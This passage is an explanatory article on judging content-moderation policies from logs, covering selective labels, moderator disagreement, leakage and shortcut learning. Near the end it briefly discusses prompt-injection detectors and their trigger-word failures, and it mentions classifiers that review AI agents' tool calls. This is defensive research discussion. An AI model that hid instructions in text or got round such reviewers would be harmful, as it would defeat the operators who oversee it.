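# Evaluating learned moderation policies from logged data

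## Moderation policies and how they are scored from logs

A moderation policy is a rule, usually a trained model, that maps the information available at a given moment to a decision to intervene or not. It differs from a platform's written rules, which state what content or conduct the platform allows, so two moderators can work under the same written rules and follow different policies. Developers can train a moderation policy on a log, which records past situations, the decisions people or software made in them, and what followed. They can then test the policy on other records from the same log, which avoids the delay and possible harm of trying an unproven policy on live users.

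The same constraint is stricter in medicine. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that nobody could let a half-trained policy treat real patients, so past patients' treatment histories may be the only training data.

Training and evaluating a model on the same log is a problem because the model can score almost perfectly by picking up traces of how moderators made and recorded their decisions, without helping the people in the forum. Whether that has happened depends on what the score measures, which depends on what the policy is meant to decide.

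### Three decisions

The simplest moderation decision is whether to remove a post. On Reddit, a site made up of many user-run communities, a moderator who reviews a post either removes or approves it, and *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) gives its model the same two options. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4.3 million of these decisions from 24 Reddit communities over five years. Human moderators made 56% of them and bots made the rest.

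Warning a thread is harder, because the decision depends on where the conversation is heading. Software can forecast whether a discussion will break down into personal attacks, and moderators have used such forecasts to step in early, according to *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025). A moderator who stays out may let a discussion escalate, but one who steps into a healthy discussion irritates the people in it, according to *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026).

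Conversations sometimes recover without intervention, so a high estimated risk after one comment is not yet a reason to trigger an alert. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) separated the decision to alert from the estimate of risk, and cut false alarms substantially without losing forecasting accuracy.

Human moderators tend to escalate their interventions from mild steps to threats and then to disciplinary action, according to *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses "moderation" only for flagging and removing content and calls active steering "facilitation", but a moderation policy can govern either.

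Moderation can also happen outside forums, as when a system reviews an AI agent's tool calls. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by issuing commands, known as tool calls, to other software. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated customer-support agent that looks up accounts and changes orders. Each time the agent proposes a call, the system either executes it directly or sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer, another language model, can approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Commercial products already use similar checks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier can check each call for destructive actions, such as mass file deletion, then allow safe calls and block risky ones (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

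### States, rewards and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a policy to choose actions that earn reward, has terms that describe all these cases. The *state* is the information the policy acts on, which may be the text of a post, the comments in a thread so far, or the agent's task and everything that has happened up to the proposed call. The *action* is the decision, here whether to intervene. The *reward* is a number that scores what followed, for instance 1 if a thread stays civil and 0 if it does not. A policy, written π, may involve chance, in which case π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

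Choosing the reward takes judgment. A reward that counts only breakdowns doesn't penalize warnings, so a policy that warned every thread might score very well while driving people away. If irritation matters, the reward has to subtract something for each warning.

The *value* of a policy is the average outcome that would follow if that policy made the decisions. Sawarni and colleagues write it as

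V(π) = E[Y(π)],

where Y(π) is the outcome of a task when π governs every intervention in it, and E stands for the average over tasks. The word "would" matters here, because the outcomes in a log followed from somebody else's decisions. The *logging policy* is whoever or whatever made those decisions, such as a team of human moderators, a word filter or a mixture of the two. Many papers say "behaviour policy" instead. The *candidate policy* is the new one that somebody wants to judge, and the literature also uses "target policy" and "evaluation policy" for it.

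In a *contextual bandit* problem, each action affects the immediate outcome but not the next context. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an advertising system that picks an advert to suit the web page a visitor is reading. The choice affects whether the visitor clicks, but not which page comes next. The log is a list of triples, each with a context, an action and an outcome, as in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026). Post removal roughly fits this description if one ignores how a removal affects the author's later behaviour, but some comments receive more than one action. The 4.3 million actions that Alipour and colleagues collected fell on only 3.7 million comments, partly because a bot may remove a comment that a human moderator then restores.

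A thread or an agent's task is a sequence, and the standard model for sequences is the *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. A policy's value is then the expected sum of the rewards along the way, often with a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. A warning after the fifth comment changes what people write in the sixth, and so changes the state for the next decision. Reviewing a tool call can change how many further calls the agent makes. Sawarni and colleagues point out that, for this reason, adding up the effects of a policy's single interventions does not in general give the gain from the policy. They also drop the Markov assumption and let each decision depend on the whole recorded history.

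### Learning and judging from a fixed log

Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the decision recorded in the log. Murphy treats it as ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input, the logged action as the correct answer, and no reward. Tsirmpas and colleagues did this, in effect, when they trained a classifier to read a comment and the three before it and predict whether a facilitator would speak next. The method assumes that whoever made the logged decisions made them well. Even if every logged decision was right, one small mistake by the model can lead it into a situation unlike any in the log, where its next choice is more likely to be wrong too. In the worst case, according to Levine and colleagues, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of decisions, so doubling the length of a conversation could quadruple them.

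Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed log, but it uses the rewards. It aims to find a policy that earns a higher reward than the logging policy did, so the new policy has to depart from the logged decisions somewhere. Levine and colleagues describe this as a matter of "what if" questions, such as what would have happened to a thread if the moderator had stayed out. The log doesn't contain that outcome, and the learning algorithm cannot try the alternative. Many of the specialised methods therefore keep the new policy close to the logging policy, for example by penalising large differences between them.

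Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a finished candidate policy from decisions that the logging policy made. In the customer-support study, one candidate reviews every proposed order cancellation and lets all other calls through. The quantity of interest is its *policy gain*, which is its value minus the value of never reviewing anything. There are several estimators for such quantities, and all of them rely on assumptions about how the logged decisions were made. Sawarni and colleagues could meet a central one by design, because they assigned each review with the equivalent of a coin toss. Forum moderators don't choose at random, so their logs don't meet that assumption by design.

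### What a good score can mean

If a candidate policy scores 95% on a part of the log held out of training, that number may measure agreement with the *labels*, the log entries that training treats as the right answers. Tsirmpas and colleagues found three working definitions of a needed intervention in earlier research: one made at the point where a discussion would otherwise escalate, one made at the point where a professional facilitator would step in, and one that a majority of people judge necessary. The same thread can receive different labels under each definition, so the same policy can receive different scores depending on which definition is used.

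O'Herlihy and Català show how much a model's score can depend on the standard used to judge it. On 26,902 Reddit decisions, their model reached an F1 of 45.7% against the human labels. F1 combines the share of the model's removals that match the label with the share of labelled removals that the model found. When a second language model checked whether the platform rules could support each decision, 92.3% passed. The two figures are not directly comparable, because F1 leaves out the posts that the model and the moderators both approved. The breakdown of errors is easier to interpret. In about 80% of the cases where the model left up a post labelled for removal, the check found that the rules could support leaving it up.

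Agreement with past moderators is a narrower measure. The label is the recorded decision, so a policy scores perfectly if it reproduces every decision in the log. How useful that policy is depends on how well the moderators judged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users who had to approve each of the agent's actions and gradually stopped paying close attention. A model that matched a log of those users' decisions would score well by repeating choices made without close attention.

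A score can also represent how much the policy's decisions improved outcomes. Only this is the policy's value. It depends on comparing what happens under the policy with what would have happened otherwise, and neither kind of agreement includes that comparison. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in the company's own testing, the automated mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. That is a useful result about detection, but the value of the check also depends on how much damage those commands would have done, what the agent did after each block, and how much good work the mistaken blocks prevented.

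### A forum with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers for an imaginary forum whose log holds 10,000 threads. The moderators made one decision per thread, warning 1,000 and leaving the other 9,000 alone. Of the warned threads, 200 broke down into personal attacks, but 600 would have done so without a warning. Of the threads left alone, 450 broke down. A real log could not contain the figure of 600, because a log records only what happened.

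The reward is 1 for a thread that stays civil and 0 for one that breaks down into attacks. Under the moderators' own policy, 200 + 450 = 650 threads broke down, so its value is 9,350 / 10,000 = 0.935. A candidate policy that never intervenes would lead to 600 + 450 = 1,050 breakdowns, 400 more than under the moderators, and a value of 0.895. Although this policy is worse and does not use the content of the threads, it agrees with the moderators on 90% of them, the 9,000 that they left alone.

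Agreement can mislead just as badly about policies that do intervene. Assume that a warning never turns a calm thread nasty. (This is a simplification, since Korre and colleagues cite evidence that needless interventions can increase toxicity.) The 1,000 warned threads then consist of 400 that the warning rescued, 200 that broke down in spite of it, and 400 that would have stayed civil anyway. Compare a policy that warns only the 400 rescued threads with one that warns only the 400 that never needed it:

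| Policy | Threads warned | Agreement with moderators | Breakdowns | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moderators' own | 1,000 | 100% | 650 | 0.935 |
| Never warn | 0 | 90% | 1,050 | 0.895 |
| Warn only the threads a warning rescues | 400 | 94% | 650 | 0.935 |
| Warn only threads that would stay civil anyway | 400 | 94% | 1,050 | 0.895 |

Both policies agree with the moderators on 9,400 threads, but the one that warns the threads that never needed a warning prevents no breakdowns. The one that warns the rescued threads prevents every breakdown that the moderators prevented, with fewer than half the warnings.

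The 90% has a counterpart in real data. Tsirmpas and colleagues asked ready-made language models to predict where a facilitator would step in, using discussions from sources including the Cornell eRulemaking Initiative. The rates they report for that forum imply that facilitators stepped in at 85 of the 335 points tested. One model, Qwen 32B, found 2 of the 85 and raised 18 false alarms. It was still right about 70% of the time, compared with about 75% for a rule that never intervenes.

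## What the labels in a moderation log record

The eRulemaking test counts 85 interventions as correct answers only because a facilitator wrote the next comment at those points. These labels don't show whether the discussion needed a facilitator there. Tsirmpas and colleagues identified three definitions of when a facilitator is needed, based on escalation, professional practice and majority judgment, but each is incomplete.

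### What each definition misses

Researchers who use the escalation definition usually take a visible event as the point where a discussion derails, such as editors asking for arbitration in a Wikipedia dispute. The event is already in the site's records, so nobody has to interpret the conversation. But many platforms record no such event, and the label doesn't cover much of what facilitators do, like summarising a long discussion, drawing in quiet participants or helping new members. It also leaves out discussions that went smoothly because somebody intervened.

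The professional definition counts every comment by a facilitator as a needed intervention. It works only where a site has facilitators who are identified in the data, and it includes remarks that hardly anyone would call interventions. In one example from Tsirmpas and colleagues, a participant introduces himself as Joe from Chicago and the facilitator thanks him, which counts as a needed intervention. This overcounting matters a great deal in broadcast discussions. Chen, Frermann and Lau (2024), in *WHoW*, found that the moderators of a US television debate series spoke more than a third of all the words, and that much of this talk coordinated the event.

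A majority vote can distinguish a rescue from a thank-you, but it requires recruiting judges, and the label doesn't record how they split, so a six-to-four vote looks the same as a ten-to-zero vote in the training data.

### How a successful warning erases its own label

The definition of escalation depends on what would happen without an intervention, which a log doesn't record for threads where moderators intervened. In the imaginary forum, 650 threads broke down, but 1,050 would have if the moderators had never warned anyone. A label based on which threads broke down therefore misses the 400 threads (38% of the 1,050) that a warning kept from breaking down.

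Marking the threads that moderators warned, which is the professional definition applied to this forum, produces different errors:

| Threads the label marks | Number marked | Would have broken down unaided | Would have stayed civil anyway | Threads missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that broke down | 650 | 650 | 0 | 400 |
| Those that moderators warned | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 450 |
| Those in either group | 1,450 | 1,050 | 400 | 0 |

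Even together, the two labels don't distinguish threads that needed a warning from threads that didn't. The log holds 800 threads with the entry "warned, stayed civil", but only half of them needed the warning.

The missing threads also distort what a model learns about risk. Of the warned threads, 60% would have broken down without a warning, but only 20% did. A model trained to predict breakdowns from this log would learn the lower figure for threads of that kind, and might rank them as less urgent than they are. The problem gets worse as moderation improves. If the warnings had prevented all 600 breakdowns, the escalation label would have missed 600 of the 1,050, or 57%.

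### Outcomes that nobody observes

A thread can continue after a warning, so the log records an outcome, but only the one that followed the warning. Removing a post usually leaves no outcome to record, because nobody can reply to a deleted post. The log therefore doesn't show whether the post would have started a fight.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It arises when past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. In their example, a US judge setting bail decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only a released defendant can fail to turn up in court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of the defendants in their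 sample, so roughly a quarter had no outcome to learn from. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive outside criminal justice too, especially where earlier decisions screened people in or out.

A model trained on such data answers a narrower question than its developers may think. Let X be the recorded information about a post, Y = 1 mean that the post causes trouble if it stays up, and D = 1 mean that the moderators left it up. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, training on the observed outcomes estimates

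P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

when the quantity of interest is P(Y = 1 | X). Suppose a forum's moderators remove nearly every post that contains a certain slur and leave up only the few that quote it in order to criticise it. Those few cause no trouble. A model trained on the outcomes of posts that stayed up could conclude that the slur is harmless.

The gap in the data is one-sided. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering it while advising a company that made very small loans. If an AI system would have refused a loan that a human officer approved, the repayment record showed who was right. If the system would have approved a loan that the officer refused, there was no repayment record because the loan was never made. Similarly, evaluators can use a moderation log to test a candidate policy on posts that it would remove but moderators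 left up, but not on posts that it would leave up but moderators removed.

D'Amour also shows how much uncertainty this creates. Let wrongly leaving up a harmful post cost 1 and wrongly removing a harmless one cost ℓ. Without further assumptions, the log narrows the difference in average cost between the candidate and the moderators only to a range of width

(1 + ℓ) × P(moderators removed the post and the candidate would leave it up).

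If both errors have a loss of 1 and these posts make up 2% of the total, the range is 0.04 wide, which is large if the moderators themselves err on only 5% of posts. The formula also holds only if a decision about one post has no effect on the outcome of another, which is doubtful within a thread.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The lenient judges' records therefore included outcomes for the kind of people that strict judges jailed. The most lenient fifth of judges jailed the smallest share of defendants. The other judges jailed a share 13 percentage points higher and cut crime, which in the New York data meant failing to appear in court, by 18.7%. Jailing the same number of additional defendants in order of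 predicted risk would have cut it by 32.9%. This comparison only adds to the defendants whom the lenient judges jailed, so the data include every outcome it needs.

A forum could use the method if its moderators differed in strictness and posts reached them more or less by chance. The second condition may fail when moderators choose cases from a shared queue. The problem is harder still when the moderator knew something that isn't in the log, such as a user's reputation. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial answers for that case.

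### When experts and language models would step in

Having people judge a discussion directly avoids the problem of missing outcomes, if the judges agree. To study how people and models make that judgment, Tsirmpas and colleagues pooled nine earlier datasets into PEFK. It covers Wikipedia and Reddit discussions, the eRulemaking forum, televised debates, broadcast panels and recorded story-sharing sessions.

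PEFK holds about 18 million comments, but 17.8 million of them come from a single archive of Wikipedia conversations that does not identify facilitators. The six datasets that do label facilitation contain about 109,000 comments, or 0.6% of the total. The label's meaning varies among these six. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, a comment counts as facilitation if it, for instance, asks a question or suggests a compromise, no matter who wrote it.

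For their survey, the researchers sampled 1,224 excerpts of six comments each and kept 721 after participants flagged the rest as malformed. They analysed the answers of ten experts in computational social science, who had first practised classifying facilitators' tactics. For each excerpt, the experts rated the case for encouraging good behaviour, for discouraging bad behaviour and for not intervening, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

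Most of the experts chose not to intervene in most discussions, and they were more confident when they made that choice. They fell into two broad groups, one choosing to encourage someone in about 20–30% of excerpts and the other in about 35–40%. Two people with rates of 25% and 38% on the same excerpts must disagree on at least 13% of them, and on more unless the second person encourages someone in every excerpt where the first does. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because eight of the ten experts labelled every hidden duplicate excerpt in the survey the same way both times. Some of the disagreement arose because the experts focused on different comments. In an argument about whether the First World War period was unjust to men, half the participants wanted to reward the politeness of the opening comments and half wanted to curb the hostility that followed.

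These were researchers reading short excerpts, not working facilitators following a community they knew, so the rates may not apply to a live forum. They do show that trained people with the same instructions can each be consistent about when to step in and still disagree with one another.

The team then gave the same task to six open language models. The models intervened far more often than the experts and may also have agreed with one another more. On 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the majority of the models. In the five most extreme cases, people were telling stories or exchanging views with no sign of a quarrel, and the researchers suspect that the models treated neutral talk as a chance to offer praise. A developer who replaced human judges with a panel of models might therefore get more consistent labels that reflect the models' tendency to intervene.

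Training on the facilitators' actual behaviour did not produce high scores either. ModernBERT, a text classifier much smaller than the language models, reached an F1 of 0.478 for predicting interventions over all datasets. About 40% of the interventions it predicted took place, and it predicted 56% of the interventions that took place. OLMo 7B, a language model that answered "intervene" almost every time, scored 0.476. ModernBERT had still learned something that OLMo 7B had not, since its F1 on the points where facilitators stayed silent was 0.609, compared with 0.007 for OLMo 7B.

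Tsirmpas and colleagues argue that the professional definition lowers these scores. Their evidence is that ModernBERT's F1 rose only to 0.594 on what should be an easier task, reading a comment and deciding whether a facilitator wrote it. If a facilitator's comments are hard to tell from anyone else's, a model that predicts when facilitators speak has to predict their small talk along with their interventions.

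The argument is plausible but incomplete. The researchers trained only the final layer of ModernBERT and gave the language models generic prompts, so stronger training might raise the scores. They also could not reproduce the F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.9 that Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara reported in 2024. In the eRulemaking forum, Qwen 32B recognised facilitators' comments with an F1 of 0.904, but its F1 for predicting when they would step in was 0.038. Indistinct comments can't explain that gap. Perhaps the facilitators' timing depended on things outside the few comments that the model read.

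### How much moderators disagree

Moderators also disagree about removal decisions, which look more clear-cut than facilitation. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) found only two studies that had measured this disagreement directly. In each, moderators reviewed comments from a large discussion community on Reddit. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of the comments in one study and 23% in the other. The moderators' answers differed from what had actually happened to the comments 26% and 28% of the time, respectively.

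Disagreement rates like these limit how well any model can match a log. Suppose that posts are assigned to moderators at random, that each moderator decides independently, and that the model sees only the post. If every moderator departs from the team's usual answer with probability e, two of them disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 23% then implies that e is about 0.13, so a model that always gave the usual answer would match about 87% of the logged decisions. If the disagreement comes entirely from posts that split the team evenly, those posts make up 46% of the total. A model would match the log on only half of them, which limits its overall match rate to 77%. For a disagreement rate of 13%, the limit is between 87% and 93%.

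A score of 99% on posts like these is therefore a reason to look for an artifact. The model may have had access to something besides the content, such as which moderator was on duty or a trace of the decision in its input. Or the test posts may have been much easier than those in the two studies.

Matching the log perfectly may not be desirable. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, then simulated releasing defendants in order of how likely a judge was to release them. This model outperformed the judges by a wide margin. They concluded that when judges departed from their usual pattern, they were mostly responding to noise.

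Test labels can also hide disagreement among the people who labelled the items. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) re-scored models on datasets in which several people had labelled each item. They compared the models with each person's stable opinion, which they estimated by setting aside answers that the same person would probably not repeat. On a task of detecting toxic comments, the probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where guessing would give 0.5. Gordon told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that models seem to get almost perfect scores, so some people trust them as a black-box test for toxicity.

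### Clear-cut violations

Moderation labels can be more reliable than raw disagreement suggests, because some apparent disagreement comes only from how people fill in a form. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators chose identical answers between 34% and 82% of the time, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and identified answers that were different but compatible, agreement was at least 72% on every question.

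Many platform rules, such as limits on comment length, also leave little to interpret. In the Reddit logs that Alipour and colleagues collected, moderators contradicted one another in about one case in seven, mostly where intent is hard to read. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Formatting violations, which made up almost 11% of undisputed cases, caused few disputes, as did spam. A very high score is therefore believable for spam or formatting but would be suspicious for trolling, so developers learn more from separate scores for each kind of violation than from one overall figure.

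Alipour and colleagues count a case as disputed only if at least two moderators took different actions on it, so "undisputed" decisions include those that nobody checked. They also treat the last action as the correct label, so the label depends on whether anyone took a second look. In 93% of the disputed cases where a bot acted first and a human last, the human restored a comment that the bot had removed. Some similar removals that no human reviewed are presumably still labeled correct in the log.

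One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". A filter like that makes the same decision every time, so a model could learn to predict its labels without learning anything about the rule the filter was supposed to enforce. A comment can also receive a decision for reasons unrelated to its text. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the whole conversation under review.

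## How a model can predict the label from traces of the decision

A model that copied the Reddit bot's "tren" filter would be using a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

Their simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. A small neural network trained on them accurately classified new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the researchers placed the shapes so that position no longer predicted the label, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

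### Why a test set from the same log misses a shortcut

Developers usually split a log at random, train on one part and test on the other. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because both parts contain the same pattern. In the star and moon pictures, rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) would all pass.

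The limit can be stated exactly. Let f be the intended rule, g the shortcut, and P(f ≠ g) the share of cases from the log's source on which they give different answers. Whatever the labels are, the expected accuracies satisfy

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f ≠ g).

If the rules disagree on 1% of such threads, their accuracies can't differ by more than one percentage point. Adding test threads from the same source makes both figures more precise but doesn't widen the gap between them. On a live forum, the same two rules might disagree on most of the threads that matter.

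Networks often learn the shortcut before the intended rule because it is easier. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the most common training objective for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and larger datasets rarely remove the available shortcuts. They describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. A moderation model could do the same by recognising which community a post came from and predicting that community's usual removal rate.

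### Traces that vanish and correlations that shift

Suppose that moderators in the imaginary forum usually lock a thread after warning it, and that the log stores each thread in its final state. A "locked" flag then appears on 95% of the 1,000 warned threads. It also appears on 1% of the other 9,000, because moderators sometimes lock threads for unrelated reasons. The rule "warn if the flag is present" marks 950 warned threads and 90 others. It matches the moderators' decisions on 950 + 8,910 = 9,860 threads, an accuracy of 98.6%. Its recall, the share of warned threads that it marks, is 95%. Its precision, the share of marked threads that moderators warned, is 950 / 1,040, or 91%.

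On the live forum, the policy has to decide before anyone has warned or locked the thread. The flag is never present at that point, so the policy never warns. This makes it equivalent to the "never warn" policy from the earlier example. Its recall is zero, but its accuracy is still 90%.

The flag is a case of leakage, which means the input contains information that would not exist at the moment of decision. Other shortcuts use information that is available at that moment, but its relation to the label changes over time. For example, suppose the log covers an election campaign, and the word "ballot" appears in 60% of warned threads and 5% of the rest. After the campaign, it appears in 5% of both.

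| Rule | Where it runs | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn if the thread is locked | On the log | 98.6% | 95% | 91% |
| Warn if the thread is locked | Live | 90% | 0% | No warnings |
| Warn if "ballot" appears | On the log | 91.5% | 60% | 57% |
| Warn if "ballot" appears | After the campaign | 86% | 5% | 10% |

The leaking policy fails on its first day of use. A developer can find the cause by comparing the live input with the training input, and can fix it by deleting the flag. The policy that relies on "ballot" may work until the campaign ends. After that it keeps issuing warnings, but they are no better than random ones, since moderators would warn 10% of threads anyway. Detecting this kind of shift in a correlation requires repeated testing on recent threads.

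### Eight types of leakage

Many researchers use "leakage" more broadly. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) count as leakage any spurious relationship between input and label that comes from data collection, sampling or processing. They found 22 papers, across 17 fields, that reported such errors in a total of 294 studies, and they sorted the errors into eight types.

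Four of the types occur when researchers don't fully separate the training data from the test data. They may have no separate test set, process both sets together, choose the input features by looking at both, or leave duplicates that appear in both. Duplicates are an obvious risk in a forum log, where a spammer may post the same message fifty times.

Another type of leakage is using features that the model should not have. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Using the locked flag as a feature is the same mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan don't divide this type further, because only someone who knows the field can judge which features are legitimate.

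The other three types involve test data that don't represent the cases of interest. The test data may be older than the training data, come from the same people as the training data, or be a biased sample. For example, leaving borderline cases of autism out of a study makes diagnosis look easier than it is. Dropping the posts that moderators disagreed about would make moderation look easier too.

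Leakage can greatly inflate a model's scores. The preprint of the survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One study had used proxies for civil war as inputs and reached near-perfect accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected errors in each study that nobody could have found by reading the papers alone, and the complex models then did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

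### Where moderation logs keep traces

A moderation log exists mainly to help people run a site, so it mixes what moderators saw with what they did. The table lists places where a label can leave a trace.

| Trace | Why it can predict the label | Before a live decision |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted-text marker | The site replaces a removed comment with a notice | Absent |
| Later edits | Authors rewrite or delete posts after a warning | Absent |
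| Template text | Moderators paste a standard notice into the threads they act on | Absent |
| Thread length | A lock cuts the discussion short | Only the length so far exists |
| Moderator's name | Some moderators are stricter or handle the worst cases | Absent if the policy acts before a moderator takes the case |
| Report queue | Users have already complained about the post | Present for reported posts only |
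| Separate sources | Violations come from one archive and harmless posts from another | All posts come from one stream |

Some of these are a problem only in certain cases. The number of comments at the time of the decision is a fair input, but the final number is not, and totals computed over a period can also include activity after the decision. A log from a report queue is suitable if the policy will run on that queue, but it represents the wrong population if the policy will run on every post.

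Deleting a suspicious field may not stop a model from inferring what it contained. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that developers had trained on past human decisions and that preferred men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. A model could similarly infer a moderator's identity from working hours or favourite phrases.

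Malicious and harmless prompts often come from separate sources in research on prompt safety, where classifiers screen the text that a language model receives from people or outside documents. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 17 datasets, and six of them contained only malicious prompts while five contained only harmless ones. For those eleven, anything that identifies the dataset also gives the label. A simple classifier using a language model's internal activity identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time.

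Fomin's detectors scored an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary testing, but only 0.912 on datasets excluded from training. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. Shortcuts are a natural explanation for the drop, but the evidence is incomplete. When Fomin disabled 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUC fell by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

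### Predicting the label from half the input

If a model can predict the label without the part of the input that is supposed to determine it, the label must have left a trace somewhere else. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), using a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers had read a photo caption and written one new sentence for each of the three labels.

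A simple text classifier trained on the new sentences alone, without the captions, chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

The workers' habits explain much of this. To contradict a caption quickly, they often added a word like "nobody" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping. Many captions described dogs, so "cat" became a sign of contradiction. Workers tended to add a purpose or a cause when writing sentences that the caption neither implied nor ruled out, which made those sentences longer. Some habits may have come from the instructions, which included an example that turned "two dogs" running through a field into "animals outdoors".

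This shows that a cue exists, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "easy" examples, which the one-sentence classifier got right, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability, but a model that relied only on those cues would have scored far below 72.7% on the hard examples. The hard examples may also be harder for other reasons.

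Those models are long out of date, but the problem with the data remains. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in examples written by language models instead of crowd workers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that reads only one sentence. The equivalent experiment for a moderation log is to train a model on every field except the post, including the hour, the moderator and the length of the thread. If it predicts removals well, evaluators need to explain why those fields are predictive.

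### Dialect and toxicity labels

A label artifact can also persist after deployment. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. They used a word-based model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. The estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.36 with "abusive" in the larger one.

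A classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% for tweets in the dialect associated with white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is possible because few of the tweets in African American English had any label other than "offensive". Their share was at most about 12%, since a 46.3% false-alarm rate on a larger share would have pushed the overall error rate above 5.7%.

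These figures don't show whether the labels were wrong, since tweets in one dialect could have been more offensive in these collections. To test the labels, the researchers collected new ratings of 1,351 tweets, telling some raters the likely dialect or asking them to consider the author's likely race. On a scale where 0 means "no" and 1 means "yes", the average answer to whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from the raters. About 75% of the raters described themselves as white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so neither average is necessarily correct.

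Unlike a locked flag, dialect is still present when a model goes live. The classifier can keep flagging harmless tweets and still score high as long as similar raters label the test data.

### Trigger words in safety classifiers

Commercial moderation tools still show related problems. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five of them and found that the tools often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. Such a word-based shortcut would explain why the tools flagged too many posts that argued against hatred or reclaimed a slur, and missed hateful posts that used coded language.

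Researchers have examined trigger words most closely in detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text to make a language model disobey its operator. A detector that blocks suspicious text before the model reads it is a moderation policy as defined here. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) looked for words much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, then had a language model write 339 harmless prompts containing one to three of these words. The four openly available detectors they tested classified fewer than 60% of these prompts correctly. One detector, ProtectAIv2, classified a question about whether to ignore a warning in code as an attack.

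As a control, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, took the 113 prompts with three trigger words, removed those words and tested the detectors again.

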